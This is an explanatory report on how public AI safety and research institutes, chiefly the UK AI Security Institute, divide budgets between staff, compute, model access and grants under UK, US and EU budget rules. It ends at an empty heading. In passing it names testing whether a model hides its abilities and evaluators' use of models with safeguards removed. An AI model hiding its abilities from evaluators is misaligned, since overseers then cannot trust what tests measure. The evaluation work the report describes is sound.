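# How public AI research and safety institutes divide their budgets between staff and computing

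## What does a public AI institute spend its money on?

A public AI institute is a government-funded body that studies artificial intelligence, tests AI models, or runs the computers that others use for this work. Governments have funded AI research for decades, but many of these institutes are recent. The UK and the US announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023. Every public AI institute has to divide its budget among staff, computing, and several smaller costs. The right split depends first on what the institute is for.

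### Three kinds of body

Safety institutes test AI models and advise governments on the results. Their central activity is evaluation, which means structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can help a novice break into a company's network. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the earliest ones, in the UK, the US and Japan, as technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. The UK body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. CAISSI evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and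 chemical weapons, signs voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. The EU's AI Office does similar testing but also regulates the European AI market, so part of its payroll goes on legal and enforcement work that AISI and CAISSI do not do.

Research institutes employ scientists, or fund them at universities, to produce new knowledge. Examples are the Alan Turing Institute in London and Mila in Montreal, a non-profit with substantial public funding. They can plan over years because they don't have to evaluate models before companies release them. When they fund university posts, their accounts may record the salaries as grants, so their payroll understates how many people they support.

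Computing facilities run machines for others to use. The main UK example is the AI Research Resource, a suite of computers for public researchers, universities and small and medium-sized firms, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. The University of Bristol operates its largest machine, Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 specialised chips. In the US, the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university science, launched a center in September 2026 to widen researchers' access to computing, as Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. Hardware and electricity normally take most of a facility's budget, and most of its staff are engineers who keep the machines running and help users.

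The categories overlap (AISI also makes research grants, for example), but they help readers avoid judging institutes with different purposes by the same budget split. A facility that spends nine-tenths of its budget on machines and a safety institute that spends nine-tenths on staff may both be spending sensibly.

### The main costs

Staff are usually the largest item in the budget of a safety or research institute. The figure to use is the full staff cost, which includes salary, benefits, pension and overheads such as a desk, a laptop and a share of the personnel department. It can be far above the advertised salary. Budgets count staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. Two half-time researchers make one FTE, as do two full-time researchers who each work half the budget year. An institute that is still hiring will therefore spend less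 on staff than its planned headcount would cost for a full year.

Compute is computing capacity for training, running or testing AI models, whether an institute owns it, rents it or gets it free. The basic hardware is the accelerator, a chip (usually a graphics processing unit, or GPU) that does the parallel arithmetic AI models need. Many accelerators linked together form a cluster. Suppliers price compute, and public facilities allocate it, in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is the use of one accelerator for one hour. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour to estimate the cost of two Chinese AI companies' training runs.

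A GPU-hour measures time on a chip and is a poor measure of the work done in that time. Utilisation is the share of available hours in which a machine does useful work, and a cluster that stands idle while researchers fix a bug costs nearly as much as a busy one. Chips also run below their peak speed while they are working. Denain and Wu assumed that ordinary training reaches only 15% to 35% of that speed. At the bottom of that range, a training run needs more than twice as many paid hours as at the top. Some spending on software engineers therefore increases the amount of work an institute gets from its compute budget.

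Model access is the cost of using models that belong to someone else. Companies keep most leading models on their own or rented servers and charge by the amount of text sent and received. Safety institutes also want access that ordinary customers cannot buy. NIST (2026) reported that developers frequently give its center models with reduced or removed safeguards, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Even if the developer charges nothing for this access, the institute needs lawyers to settle the terms and staff who can handle the model safely.

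Some of that testing has to happen on secure premises. The agreements NIST described support work in classified environments, which generally requires controlled rooms, isolated networks and staff with security clearances. Classified material also can't be processed on an ordinary cloud account, which limits where the computing can take place.

Contractors supply skills that an institute needs only for a while, such as chemists to write test questions or security specialists to build a mock company network. An institute can also get work done through partnerships. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of models' risk in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI in October 2026. Grants pay outside researchers for work that the institute wants but does not direct from day to day. Much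 of the money for contractors and grants pays salaries, so the staff line is a poor guide to how many people a budget supports.

The rest of the budget pays for support, which includes finance, legal advice, ordinary office computing and travel. Some institutes include these costs in the full staff cost and others list them separately, so an analyst comparing two budgets has to make sure that each cost is counted once. Budget rules also complicate the comparison, because governments often treat the purchase of a cluster differently from a salary or a cloud bill.

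### Training, fine-tuning and running a model

An AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to an input. The amount of computing a project needs depends on whether the researchers create those weights, adjust them or only use them.

Training from scratch creates a model's weights. Developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Because the chips constantly exchange results, they must all be available at the same time and have very fast connections.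 A public institute may train small models for research, but almost none can afford to train a leading one.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this later stage of training as needing a moderate amount of computing and a lot of labour, because people have to write, label and check the examples. It can cost very little if a stronger model supplies the examples instead. The report cites a reported figure of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, excluding the cost of its original training. Safety researchers might fine-tune a freely downloadable model to test how easily someone could remove its safeguards. If a company keeps a model's weights private, researchers need the company's cooperation to fine-tune it.

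Running a model, which engineers call inference, leaves the weights as they are. A single answer costs very little, and for a simple list of exam questions the bill hardly matters. It matters much more for agents, which are models that plan, use software tools and work through long tasks by themselves. An evaluator gives each attempt a token budget, a limit on the text the model may read and write, counted in tokens (fragments of words). The cost is then roughly

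cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token.

A hypothetical test with 200 tasks, 10 attempts at each, 5 million tokens per attempt and a price of $2 per million tokens would cost $20,000. If the evaluator raised the token budget tenfold and the model used all of it, the test would cost $200,000 without any extra work by staff. A low token limit saves money but may understate what a model can do. The AI Security Institute found that a higher limit changes the measured capability of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve.

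The budget line for running a model depends on where the model runs. If an institute downloads a model and runs it on rented accelerators, it pays for compute. If it sends the same questions to a company's servers, it pays for model access, though most of that money still buys time on chips. An accurate count of an institute's computing costs has to include both.

An institute can need a lot of compute even if it never trains a model for release. Denain and Wu estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went on work such as trial runs, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. This is a small sample, and none of the three companies is a public body, but public laboratories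 also have to pay for repeated attempts and failed experiments.

### What an institute buys, what it uses and what the government spends

An institute's own budget is easily confused with the resources it uses without paying and with its government's total spending on AI. The UK's announcements of October 2026 included all three. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) put the whole package at around £600 million, with the biggest part for biosecurity. AISI was to get an additional £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid use of their models and can't be spent on salaries or rent. Treating the £600 million as AISI's money would overstate its new funding about fivefold.

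The gap between budgeted and used compute causes more trouble, because free computing often does not appear in an institute's accounts. Budgeted compute is what the institute pays for, while used compute also includes whatever it receives from a national facility, another department or a company. The AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, lists priority access to over £1.5 billion of national compute among its resources. That figure covers whole national programmes shared with many other researchers, so it is not AISI's income and does not show how many hours its staff use. Not every safety institute can count on such an arrangement. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) contrasts AISI with the EU AI Office, whose strategy for obtaining compute it calls unclear.

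Officials sometimes calculate the monetary value of free computing time. UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, gives successful applicants for one scheme up to 10,000 GPU-hours and no money. Businesses must compare the value of those hours with the cost of their project. Under the rules in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the free compute may make up no more than a set share of that cost, ranging from 25% to 70% depending on the size of the firm and the type of research. One can value an institute's free hours in the same way, by multiplying them by a market price, and add the result to its budget. In a national total, however, adding this value would count the computing twice, because the government has already counted the cost of building and running the cluster.

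### An invented budget

Suppose a safety institute has $10 million a year, the amount CAISSI receives according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The rest of this example is invented. The institute employs 30 full-time-equivalent staff at a full cost of $200,000 each, so it spends 30 × $200,000 = $6 million on staff and has $4 million left for everything else.

| Item | Amount ($ million) | Share of budget |
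|---|---|---|
| Staff | 6.0 | 60% |
| Grants to outsiders | 1.0 | 10% |
| Secure premises | 0.8 | 8% |
| Contractors | 0.7 | 7% |
| Rented compute | 0.6 | 6% |
| Model access | 0.5 | 5% |
| Support | 0.4 | 4% |
| Total | 10.0 | 100% |

Compute looks like a minor expense here, smaller than contractors, and its share of spending looks smaller still compared with AI companies. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, a research organisation, for periods in 2025, compute made up about 70% of expenses at Anthropic, 62% at Z.ai and 57% at MiniMax. Part of that is the cost of serving customers, which a public institute does not have, but research compute alone was still between 42% and 59% of expenses.

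Suppose the institute also has 1 million free GPU-hours on a national cluster, or about 114 accelerators running continuously for a year. This is a realistic size for a large award, since the UK government's *AI open access call* let a single project apply for up to 1.4 million hours. At $2 per hour, within Denain and Wu's range, the free time is worth $2 million. The institute then uses $12 million of resources in all, of which $2.6 million, or 22%, is compute, compared with 6% in the table, which omits the free time. At $1.50 per hour the share is 18%, and at $3.00 it is 28%.

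The market price probably overstates what the free hours are worth to the institute, because people use more of something when it is free. If the institute had to pay, it might drop the least useful experiments and buy only 300,000 hours, for $600,000. Compute would then make up about 11% of its resources. A fair estimate is between 11% and 28%, and only the institute's own researchers could narrow that range much.

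If the institute lost access to the cluster, replacing all its GPU-hours at $2 each would take half of the $4 million left after staff costs, which is as much as it spends on ten of its 30 people. Access could be paused, since the terms of the open access call allow this for high-priority projects and urgent national requirements. An institute with spare hours and too few engineers can't exchange the hours for staff, even though one post costs as much as 100,000 GPU-hours at that price.

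## Why can a government not move money freely between salaries and machines?

An institute can't turn free GPU-hours into salaries, and often it can't move its own money into salaries either, because legislatures and finance ministries restrict what public money may buy and when. The UK separates investment from day-to-day costs. The US mainly restricts the purpose and timing of spending, and the EU directly caps the number of permanent posts. A computing cluster can therefore be easy to fund under one system and hard to fund under another, even at the same price.

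### The UK's limits

HM Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, gives each department a Departmental Expenditure Limit (DEL) for spending it can plan and control. The DEL is split into a resource limit, which covers operating spending such as pay, electricity and most bought-in services, and a capital limit, which covers new assets and research. Within the resource limit, the Treasury also caps administration, which means policy advice, finance, personnel and other work away from the front line. The rest of the resource limit is programme spending. Costs too volatile to plan fall outside the DEL, in a category called Annually Managed Expenditure (AME).

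HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance* (2025) lists the transfers a department may make between these budgets. The rules for 2025-26 mostly allow transfers in only one direction.

| Move | May a department do it without a special exception? |
|---|---|
| Resource to capital | Yes, except from protected pots |
| Capital to resource | No |
| Administration to programme | Yes |
| Programme to administration | No |
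| Other resource money to depreciation | Yes |
| Depreciation to anything else | No, and the Treasury will not approve exceptions |

The stated purpose of the second rule is to stop departments from using investment money for current spending. The Treasury has a strong motive to enforce the second rule because of the government's main fiscal rule, which requires it to cover current spending, including depreciation, from revenue by 2029-30 but lets it borrow to invest. Moving money from capital to resource budgets makes that target harder to meet, even though total spending stays the same. A department that wants an exception must apply in the same way as for emergency funds and show what it has already cut.

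AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In February 2026, DSIT asked Parliament for final 2025-26 limits of £1,177.5 million for resource spending, including a limit of £365.4 million for administration, and £14,486.3 million for capital spending (DSIT, 2026). These figures are limits, not amounts spent.

The resource figure also included £502.1 million of depreciation, the yearly charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. The Treasury includes it in budgets so that departments take account of the cost of owning assets. The charge involves no cash payment, and the department can't use that part of the limit to pay anyone. Without depreciation, DSIT had about £675 million of resource money to spend, and its capital limit was more than 21 times that amount.

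Capital is also easier to keep from one year to the next. A department of DSIT's size may carry forward up to 0.75% of its resource limit and 1.5% of its capital limit if it forecasts the underspend before the winter revision of its budget. On the 2025-26 figures, this is at most £9 million of resource and £217 million of capital. The Treasury may allow more for investment programmes with a capital budget above £50 million. An institute that hires more slowly than it planned can therefore lose the unspent salary money, unless its salaries count as capital.

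### When a salary counts as capital

Many salaries in science count as capital. HM Treasury follows the European System of Accounts 2010, an international accounting standard that treats the knowledge research produces as a lasting asset. DSIT's capital limit therefore covers mostly research, with a smaller share for buildings and equipment. For the following year, DSIT (2026) budgeted £14.1 billion for research and development, 92% of its £15.2 billion capital limit.

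To count as research, work must seek new findings, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and produce results that others could reproduce or use. The pay of people who conduct or manage such work counts as capital spending, as does the cost of an office that mostly manages research contracts. Payroll and personnel services, press work, policy advice and routine data collection count as resource spending, even when researchers depend on them. If practically all of a unit's work is research, its whole budget counts as capital. Otherwise, the department divides the costs where it sensibly can.

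The boundary is hard to apply to a body that tests AI models. HM Treasury counts developing new or better testing methods as research, but excludes laboratories whose main purpose is to test products and check that they meet standards. Inventing a way to detect whether a model hides its abilities would qualify, but running an established set of tests on every new model probably would not, even if the same person did both. DSIT lists £60 million for AISI as research and development in 2026-27, so it evidently regards much of the institute's work as research.

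A cloud contract can fall on either side. The general rules on services, research and leases point to these treatments:

- A subscription for email, file storage or other office systems is a service, and scores as resource.
- Rented accelerators that run an experiment are a cost directly attributable to research, and should score as capital in the year the institute uses them.
- A contract that gives the institute control of particular machines for several years may be a lease. Most of its value then scores as capital on the day the machines become available.

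A finance team would want the Treasury's agreement before relying on the second or third treatment, because only the Treasury can make the final decision on how a transaction counts against a budget. DSIT has itself budgeted for some cloud computing as resource spending, switching £21.5 million from capital to resource for 2026-27 within the part of its budget that pays for corporate and running costs. This was an exception to the rules, which normally forbid switches in that direction.

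HM Treasury's *Consolidated budgeting guidance 2026 to 2027* (2026) replaced the earlier edition in March 2026. DSIT's 2026-27 budget still classes research as capital, but the treatment of depreciation has changed. HM Treasury's *Central Government Supply Estimates 2026-27 Vote on Account* (2026) announced that, for most departments, depreciation would move from resource DEL to resource AME. DSIT's resource limit for 2026-27 therefore excludes depreciation. The limit rose by 36% on a like-for-like basis, although the headline figure fell from £1,177.5 million the year before to £917.8 million.

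### A cluster against a cloud contract

Suppose an institute can buy a cluster for £10 million or sign a five-year cloud contract at £2 million a year. The cluster arrives on the first day of the budget year, lasts five years and is then worth nothing. Electricity, operators and tax are left out, and the equal prices are only an assumption. (Real prices of owning and renting differ a good deal.) The yearly depreciation is

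£10 million ÷ 5 years = £2 million.

| Arrangement | Limit it uses | Year 1 (£ million) | Each of years 2 to 5 (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the cluster | Capital | 10 | 0 |
| Depreciation on the cluster | Resource, protected (AME from 2026-27) | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud contract as an ordinary service | Resource | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud contract as a research cost | Capital | 2 | 2 |

A £10 million machine seems to cost £20 million, because its price is counted once when the institute pays and again as the machine wears out. The Treasury avoids this double count by leaving depreciation out of its total for a department's spending, and an analyst adding up an institute's budget should do the same. Research salaries and cloud bills that are budgeted as capital aren't counted twice, because departments charge depreciation only on assets in their accounts, where they record most research spending as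 an ordinary expense.

If the contract counts as a lease, the capital entry is the present value of the payments, meaning what they are worth today after an allowance for interest. With payments at the end of each year and an interest rate of 4%, this is

2/1.04 + 2/1.04² + 2/1.04³ + 2/1.04⁴ + 2/1.04⁵ = £8.9 million.

That £8.9 million counts against the capital budget in the first year. The institute then records depreciation of about £1.8 million every year, plus interest, which counts as resource spending and falls from about £0.4 million to under £0.1 million. In the budget, a lease is therefore much closer to a purchase than to a service, although the institute pays the same £2 million a year in cash.

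The easier option depends on whether the department has more room in its capital or its resource budget. A department with spare capital and little resource will prefer the cluster, because the ordinary cloud service takes £2 million a year from the money that pays for non-research staff, enough for 20 posts at a full cost of £100,000 each. A department whose capital is already committed for the year may prefer the cloud contract, since the cluster needs all £10 million at once. Late delivery can also cause trouble. If the machines arrive in April instead of March, the £10 million falls into the next budget year. The purchase is too small to qualify for the extra flexibility that large programmes get, so it has to fit within the department's ordinary carry-forward.

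### The United States

The US federal budget has no general division between capital and operating spending. Congress appropriates money to accounts, and a single account can often pay for salaries, equipment and contracts. Federal law requires an agency to spend the money for the purposes and within the period Congress set, and not to exceed the amount. Many appropriations last one year, while others last several years or until the agency has spent them. NIST's main research appropriation normally lasts until spent, so the agency does not automatically lose the money if hiring is slow one year.

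Agencies need permission in law to move money from one account to another, which is called a transfer. They can usually move money within an account themselves, which is called reprogramming. But the yearly act that funds NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, normally requires 15 days' notice to the appropriations committees for large changes. The threshold for adding to an existing program is $500,000 or 10%, whichever is less. The committees also expect notice before an agency cuts a program's staff by 10%. A manager who wanted to cut a tenth of the staff to pay for accelerators would probably have to explain this to Congress first.

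The US government sorts its spending into object classes by what the money buys. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, defines these classes in Circular A-11, its manual for preparing and carrying out the budget. Pay and benefits form one group, contractual services and supplies a second, and acquisition of assets, which includes equipment, a third. A cloud bill normally goes under contractual services with much other contract work, so computing is hard to find in published tables such as NIST's. The classes do not legally limit spending unless Congress writes a limit into the appropriation.

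An agency also needs an authorized position for a new employee, which is permission to employ someone in a particular job. Budget requests list these positions as well as FTEs. Congress mostly controls the money, but the White House or the department can freeze hiring or cap headcount while the appropriation stays the same. The agency can then spend the salary money on a contract far more easily than on a new employee.

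The strictest rule for machines is up-front funding. Circular A-11 requires an agency to have enough money for a complete capital asset, or for a part that is useful by itself, before it commits to buying. A $10 million cluster therefore needs $10 million of spending authority in the first year, even if the supplier would accept instalments. The rule is meant to stop agencies from starting projects that later Congresses have to finish or abandon. Unlike a British department, the agency does not charge depreciation to its later appropriations, so only the cluster's running costs count against them in years two to five.

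With authority for a multi-year contract, the agency can spread the cost of the cloud contract over several years. It needs the first year's $2 million plus the estimated cost of cancelling, and then $2 million from each later appropriation. OMB limits agencies' ability to avoid the purchase rule by leasing equipment instead. If a lease runs for more than 75% of the asset's economic life, or the present value of its payments exceeds 90% of the asset's market value, OMB requires most of the money at the start. A five-year lease of a whole cluster that lasts five years exceeds the 75% limit. A contract for shared cloud capacity, which reserves no particular machine, normally avoids this requirement.

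When Congress misses its budget deadline, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which funds agencies at about the previous year's rate and generally bars new activities. An institute can then keep paying its existing staff and continue an existing cloud contract, but it may have to wait months for its first computing cluster.

### The European Union

The EU's budget for 2021 to 2027 has a separate heading, with its own ceiling, for the administration of the EU institutions, and most Commission officials' salaries come from it. Programmes such as Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Digital Europe, which funds computing and other digital projects, fall outside that heading. A programme can pay for some supporting staff and technical help through its own administrative lines, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments set the size of those lines in the yearly budget.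 The Commission can move limited sums between lines on its own, but it needs the consent of Parliament and the governments for larger changes.

A limit on posts also restricts spending on permanent staff. Each EU institution's budget includes an establishment plan, which lists its posts by grade. The EU's financial rules make the total number of posts an absolute limit, so the Commission can't appoint an official without a free post, however much money it has. It may change the grades of up to 10% of posts, excluding the most senior ones, if the total number and cost don't rise. Contract staff fall outside the plan, so new technical units such as the EU AI Office tend to hire specialists on fixed terms, often limited to six years.

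In the example, a programme could pay for either the cluster or the cloud contract without needing any posts, provided its founding law covers such spending. Twenty permanent researchers at the same total cost would need twenty posts, and the programme could not use unspent money to create them. The EU also separates permission to sign a contract from permission to pay the bills. A firm five-year contract can therefore use €10 million of signing authority in the first year, just as the purchase does, even though the payments are spread over five years. Officials often avoid this by agreeing general terms with a supplier and ordering one year at a time.

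### Do the rules favour machines over people?

Critics of the UK system have good arguments. A department can use salary money to buy a computing cluster without a special exception, but it needs one to use computing money for salaries. Selling an asset adds little to the salary budget. The department may ask to give the proceeds to the Treasury and receive 3.5% of that amount each year as extra resource budget, which pays for staff. Selling a building for £10 million would therefore provide £350,000 a year, enough for three or four people at £100,000 each, and only for the years in which the Treasury has already set resource budgets.

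But DSIT's large capital limit is weak evidence for the criticism. Almost two-thirds of the 2025-26 figure went to UK Research and Innovation, which funds a great deal of university research, and much of the cost of research is pay. Because the Treasury scores research as capital, a researcher and an accelerator can draw on the same limit. An institute with £10 million of research capital in one year could buy the cluster or pay 100 researchers at £100,000 each, and the switching rules would not stand in the way. (Keeping those researchers for five years would cost £50 million, which is a better reason for caution about hiring than anything in the guidance.)

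The rules are much stricter for staff who support research without doing it. Recruiters, lawyers, security officers and policy advisers are paid from the resource budget, and their salaries often count towards the administration cap as well. When the UK Space Agency joined DSIT in April 2026, its corporate staff costs moved from capital to administration, and DSIT needed the Treasury's agreement to adjust the budgets. An AI institute could therefore have plenty of money for accelerators and scientists but be unable to add the recruiters it needs to hire those scientists.

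The case for the ring-fence is that ministers and managers under pressure cut investment first, since nobody loses a service that day. Lord Darzi's government-commissioned review of 2024 found, for example, that England's health service had taken £4.3 billion from capital budgets between 2014-15 and 2018-19 to cover day-to-day deficits. It linked years of low investment to crumbling buildings and outdated equipment. Longer budgets also help protect investment. Civil Service World's *Budget* reported that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, would set capital budgets for five years and extend them every two years, to end "funding cliff edges". DSIT now has capital budgets to 2029-30 and resource budgets only to 2028-29.

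This argument is strong for hospitals and broadband, but weaker for a computing cluster that may be out of date in five years. The ring-fence also protects money for buying a machine without supplying money to run it. A department may have to cover electricity, maintenance and general technical support from its resource budget every year, though HM Treasury asks departments to plan for these costs when they invest. Moving depreciation out of the resource DEL may make buying machines more attractive. In 2025-26, a department that owned more machines than it had planned for could have had to cover the depreciation with money meant for pay. That risk may now be lower, unless the Treasury demands savings elsewhere when a department's AME rises.

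Budget rules outside the UK can have the opposite bias. The US testing center at NIST reportedly has $10 million a year. Under the up-front rule, the cluster in the example would use the whole first-year budget, while the cloud contract would use a fifth of it plus a reserve for cancellation. A small American institute therefore has a reason to rent that is unrelated to the price of accelerators. The EU's limit on posts does disadvantage permanent staff, but it favours contractors and fixed-term staff as much as machines.

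A British institute's practical remedy is to ask for the right mix of staff and computing money early. DSIT arranged its £21.5 million cloud switch in time for the budget it put to Parliament in May 2026. The limits for a given year cannot be changed after the winter revision, so an institute that discovers in February that it needs engineers more than accelerators must wait until at least April.

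## How does the UK AI Security Institute divide its resources?

AISI had a planned research budget of £66 million in 2025-26, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to national computers funded from other budgets. The government's main announcements don't break down AISI's funding into staff, compute, contracts and grants. Headcount and likely pay suggest that staff costs were between a fifth and a half of the £66 million.

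### From a start-up fund to a yearly budget

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a meeting in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. That year the government gave £100 million to a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute in November.

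| Period | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million | Start-up funding announced for the taskforce |
| 2025-26 | £66 million | Planned research budget |
| 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £60 million a year | Planned research budget, £240 million in all |
| Announced October 2026 | £120 million | Additional, with no period given |

The £100 million was never an annual budget, so the later figure of £66 million does not represent a cut of a third. The step down to £60 million was a real cut, of 9%. DSIT (2025) described the £60 million a year as enough to "maintain current operations", and kept it flat for four years. If prices rise by 2% a year, the 2029-30 budget will be worth

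£60 million ÷ 1.02⁴ = £55.4 million

in 2025-26 money, which is 16% less than AISI had that year. DSIT was more generous to most of the other bodies in the same plan. UK Research and Innovation's budget was to rise by 13% between 2025-26 and 2029-30, and that of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, was to more than double. Of the nine budgets DSIT listed, only AISI's and the UK's contribution to EU programmes were due to be lower at the end of the period than at the start.

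All of these are plans, and actual spending may differ. DSIT called its figures a guide and reserved the right to move money between years or away from programmes that underspend.

### The extra £120 million

The budget stayed flat for only a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing new AI systems, research and technical standards. HM Treasury did not state the period the money covers or reserve any of it for compute. It gave more detail about other items in the package, splitting £165 million for biosecurity between a new laboratory and work on surveillance and medicines. Stan (2026) reported in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the AI Economics Institute's £23 million covers three years.

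What AISI can do each year depends heavily on the period over which the £120 million is spread. The table below adds that money, in equal yearly amounts, to the £60 million already planned.

| If the £120 million covers | Extra per year | AISI's yearly total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years, 2026-27 to 2029-30 | £30 million | £90 million | 50% |
| Three years, 2027-28 to 2029-30 | £40 million | £100 million | 67% |
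| Two years, 2027-28 to 2028-29 | £60 million | £120 million | 100% |

The three-year period is only a guess, but a reasonable one, because departments' capital budgets already run to 2029-30 and half of 2026-27 had passed by the time of the announcement. Describing the increase as a doubling of AISI's budget assumes the shortest period in the table.

An extra £40 million a year could pay for about 290 technical staff at a full cost of £139,000 each (a figure worked out below). Or it could pay to rent about 3,000 accelerators all year, at $2 per GPU-hour and $1.33 to the pound, which is more than half the number in Isambard-AI. AISI took over two years to recruit its first 100 or so technical staff, so it would struggle to spend most of the money on new employees right away. Compute, model access, contractors and grants will probably take a larger share of the new money than of the existing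 budget, at least in the first year or two.

### Estimating the cost of staff

In July, DSIT (2026) wrote in its annual report and accounts for 2025-26 that AISI had "grown to over a 100 technical staff". Estimating a wage bill from that figure also requires assumptions about how many other staff there are, such as policy advisers, project managers and security officers, and what everyone earns. AISI has advertised technical posts with salaries of about £65,000 to £145,000, and most employees will earn less than the top of that range.

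The employer then pays a pension contribution of about 29% of salary and national insurance, a payroll tax, at 15% of salary above £5,000. Suppose overheads add £10,000 a year. A researcher on £90,000 would then cost

£90,000 + £26,100 + £12,750 + £10,000 = £138,850.

The other full costs in this table come from the same calculation. Every headcount and average salary is an assumption, except the minimum of 100 technical staff.

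| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Average salary | £70,000 | £90,000 | £110,000 |
| Full cost of each | £110,000 | £139,000 | £168,000 |
| Other staff | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| Average salary | £45,000 | £50,000 | £60,000 |
| Full cost of each | £74,000 | £81,000 | £96,000 |
| Total staff cost | £14.0 million | £21.0 million | £29.7 million |
| Share of £66 million | 21% | 32% | 45% |

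On these assumptions, AISI had between £36 million and £52 million left in 2025-26 for expenses other than staff. Staff may still have been its largest single expense, but probably took up less than half of the budget, compared with 60% at the invented institute described earlier.

The true figure could be lower than the middle estimate for two reasons. AISI was growing, so its average headcount for the year was below its year-end headcount. Some of the other staff, such as policy advisers, may have been paid from DSIT's administration budget, since the £66 million was for research and development. If DSIT paid for all 70 of them this way, AISI's staff cost would fall to £15.3 million, or 23% of its budget.

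Contract notices, which public bodies publish when they buy goods or services, could narrow the estimate. But a notice usually gives the most a contract could cost over its full term, which may be several years, and the final bill can be much smaller. The answer to a parliamentary question about one year's actual spending on pay, cloud services and grants would be a better source.

### Grants to outside researchers

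Part of the remaining money goes to researchers at universities, companies and non-profits. AISI has run three main programmes:

- The Systemic Safety Grants, announced in May 2024 with £8.5 million, pay for research on protecting society and its infrastructure from the effects of AI.
- The Challenge Fund, opened in 2025 with £5 million, offers up to £200,000 a project for work on safeguards and on keeping AI systems under control.
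- The Alignment Project, for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, started in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. Some of that comes from partners, including AI companies and other governments.

These add up to £40.5 million. Even if AISI provided all of it and spent it within three years, grants would average £13.5 million a year, about a fifth of the 2025-26 budget. The true share is probably much smaller, because partners contribute and projects can run longer.

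Grants also raise the share of the budget spent on labour. If AISI spent £8 million a year on grants and three-quarters of that went on pay at other institutions, the middle estimate for labour would rise from £21 million to £27 million, or 41% of the budget. Grants let AISI fund researchers at other institutions without recruiting them into the civil service, though it can't reassign them to test a new model at short notice.

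### Computers on another budget

AISI can spend little on machines relative to its ambitions because it has priority access to national computers, which the government buys separately. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for AISI and a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. According to IFA Magazine, the government set aside £400 million to put new chips in the national AI supercomputer, which is more than six years of AISI's planned budget of £60 million a year.

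The value of this arrangement depends on how much time AISI uses. Suppose it used a tenth of Isambard-AI for a year:

5,448 accelerators × 8,760 hours × 10% = 4.8 million GPU-hours.

At $2 an hour, that would cost about £7.2 million to rent, or £5.4 million to £10.7 million across the price range used earlier. To pay £7.2 million from its own budget, AISI would have to cut about 50 technical posts. Free access also means that AISI doesn't have to buy and run a cluster, and that another organisation bears the depreciation charge. Its researchers can test ideas on hundreds of accelerators without AISI first having to find the capital.

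Such machines are most useful for research on models whose weights AISI can download, and for training small models in experiments. They are much less useful for testing the leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. To test those models, AISI has to pay the developer or accept free access. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An institute with millions of free GPU-hours could still run short of money while testing a new model.

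AISI also depends on developers for access to their models, which a bigger compute budget would not secure. DSIT's annual report said AISI had access agreements with the major developers and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Later in the year, however, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

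AISI also depends on other parts of government because it does not own the national machines, so it has limited influence over which chips the government buys or when upgrades arrive. Of the £400 million, £150 million was for chips designed to run finished models. These would suit tests of downloadable models, but the government chose them partly to support British chip companies. If demand from other users grows, ministers will have to keep defending AISI's priority over them.

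### The loss of its parent department

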